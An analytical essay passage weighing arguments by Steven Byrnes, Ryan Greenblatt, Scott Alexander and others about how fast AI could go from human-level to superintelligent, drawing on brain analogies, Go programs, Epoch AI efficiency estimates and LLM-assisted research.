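Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for research output Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, argued in detail for a slower takeoff in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects early versions of the algorithm to be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime. A company with a huge cluster could run one anyway, so somebody would have used a less efficient system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers would also combine the new algorithm with language models, or train it on human text first, because that would give useful results sooner. The early automation and the use of language models or human text would both spread the change over a longer time.

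Byrnes replied that imitation would get in the way. He argued that a student with a brain device that made them repeat whatever they heard would probably understand less. He added that a hybrid no better than a language model would not contradict his estimate of 30 person-years, which starts only when the new system does something language models can't.

That second point makes the claim easier to defend but also weakens it. As language models improve, a new algorithm has to be better before it impresses anyone, so its starting point moves closer to superintelligence. The remaining research then shrinks partly because of how the starting point is defined. A world in which language models already do most research is also very different from the unprepared world Byrnes describes.

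Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagreed about what the history of Go programs implies for AI. Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played well but could not beat the best people, and he compared the new algorithm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that on this analogy language models would first automate a substantial part of human work, and the new approach would then need a year or two and vast computing power to overtake the best people. He estimated that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much computing to get from skilled human play to far above the best human.

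How much delay this factor causes depends on how efficient the first human-level system is, which nobody can measure in advance. If it runs on ten chips, 300 times as many is 3,000, which a large company could supply at once. If it already fills the largest data centre in the world, expanding it 300-fold could take years of building.

Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips taking an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. He gave a 10% chance to a sudden jump, equal to at least two years of progress, happening before AI could fully automate AI research. His estimate for takeoff, six months to a few years, overlaps with Byrnes's estimate of zero to two years. They disagree more about how much warning people would get, and about whether the first superintelligence would come from a small group or from the company with the most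 chips.

### What follows from the human brain

The brain proves that a learner this capable can exist. It is weaker evidence about how long people would take to build one. Byrnes relies on the algorithm being short, but a short algorithm can take a long time to find. Greenblatt noted that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet people needed many years of research to develop them.

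Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* drew the opposite lesson from evolution, arguing that the brain's algorithm probably combines many separate ideas because natural selection works in small steps, each of which has to be useful. If there were 20 such ideas and researchers had found 12, they might have an AGI that was very expensive to run or no better than an unskilled person, and could need years to find the rest. Byrnes answered that an incomplete set would do nothing that language models could not. A third commenter suggested a possible reason, using the steam engine as an analogy. People developed it through cruder engines that worked, but someone copying a finished one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

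Human achievements are also poor evidence of what a single brain can do. Farming and computers took thousands of generations, and each generation learned from earlier ones. One critic argued that even the correct algorithm would do nothing interesting without years of teaching, and knew of no brilliant person who had grown up without human contact. Byrnes agreed that a system would need a suitable environment, but thought simple simulated worlds and internet access would be enough. Curious people with a library often teach themselves to expert level. This answer is reasonable, but it means a brain-like learner would also owe much of its ability to human writing.

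Some critics doubt that the cortex holds an undiscovered algorithm. One cited the researcher Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets, and noted that several newer types of network match the transformer without clearly beating it. If very different designs perform about equally well, the amount of computing may matter more than the design. However, these networks all learn from text in much the same way, so their training method may limit them all in the same way.

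### What follows from the history of machine learning

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes examines the history of language models, which could show how much research a new kind of AI needs after its central idea is found. One school of thought holds that people quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other holds that thousands of person-years of work go into small improvements that together make training many times more efficient. A sudden takeoff is much more consistent with the first view than with the second.

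The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a roughly 4,000-fold fall over eight years. This seems to favour the second school, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes better data as well as better algorithms in such progress. Byrnes thinks improvements to the learning algorithm itself have contributed less than tenfold since the transformer.

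Byrnes attributes part of the gap to the transformer's efficiency advantage over older networks, which grows with model size. Suppose the advantage was fivefold in the small models of 2018 and 50-fold in the large models of 2025. Epoch's method would count the difference as tenfold progress after 2018, even if nobody had changed the algorithm.

He checks this against a concrete case. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and a recent program called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down as follows:

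| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Programs that use the hardware better | 2.5 |

The factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses chosen to fit the total. If they are roughly right, better data saved more than better algorithms did. A brain-like learner would depend much less on prepared data, and cheap training runs would let its makers test ideas faster.

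The comparison leaves out much of the research that made language models useful. Byrnes separately lists reinforcement learning, step-by-step reasoning, tool use and methods for handling long texts, which are hard to capture in a figure for training efficiency. A new algorithm might need its own equivalents. Byrnes does not consider the history strong evidence for either school.

### Language models and the search for the algorithm

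In 2025 Byrnes gave two answers to the objection that language models would find the new algorithm before people did. He expected the models to remain helpful research tools, like a programming library or Google search. He also said that if they did find it, the world afterward would be just as dangerous.

The first answer has not held up well. METR has since tentatively attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. Language models have also produced new results in mathematics, such as a disproof of the unit distance conjecture in geometry, which is far more than a search engine can do. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) also doubts that transformers are enough for the most powerful AI, but now considers it more likely that transformers will speed up the search for their successor.

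Byrnes's second answer supports his claim about speed better than his claim about where the algorithm would be found. If AI agents at a large company found it, that company would already have the chips to use it, so a small group would have little chance of finding it first. But the remaining research would take less time. If 1,000 agents working at human speed could divide the work perfectly, they would finish thirty person-years of it in 11 days.

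Byrnes has not changed his mind about language models themselves. In a discussion of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), he said that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever". He argues that reinforcement learning gives a model far less information per hour of computing than imitation does. AlphaZero took only a few days to go beyond centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go. By contrast, mathematicians can understand the disproof of the unit distance conjecture with concepts they already have.

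Critics replied that a little information can matter a great deal. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will practically never solve it, with odds of one in 10²⁰. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Byrnes uses much the same example to argue that the model has learned no new way of solving the problem. But the new algorithm he expects may also combine known ideas, in which case this kind of reliability could be enough to find it.

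Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) accepts that AGI may need a new idea but expects no sharp break. The transformer has led the field for nine years. By a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, something that has lasted nine years has a chance of

9 / (9 + t)

of lasting t more. For three years this is 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of an equally important idea by then. Alexander expects companies to turn to new ideas only when language models stop improving, and progress to continue from there at about the same rate.

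This is plausible for a successor that needs as much computing power as today's models. It fits Byrnes's algorithm badly, because a company whose data centres could train the new system a thousand times over would have no reason to continue at the old pace.
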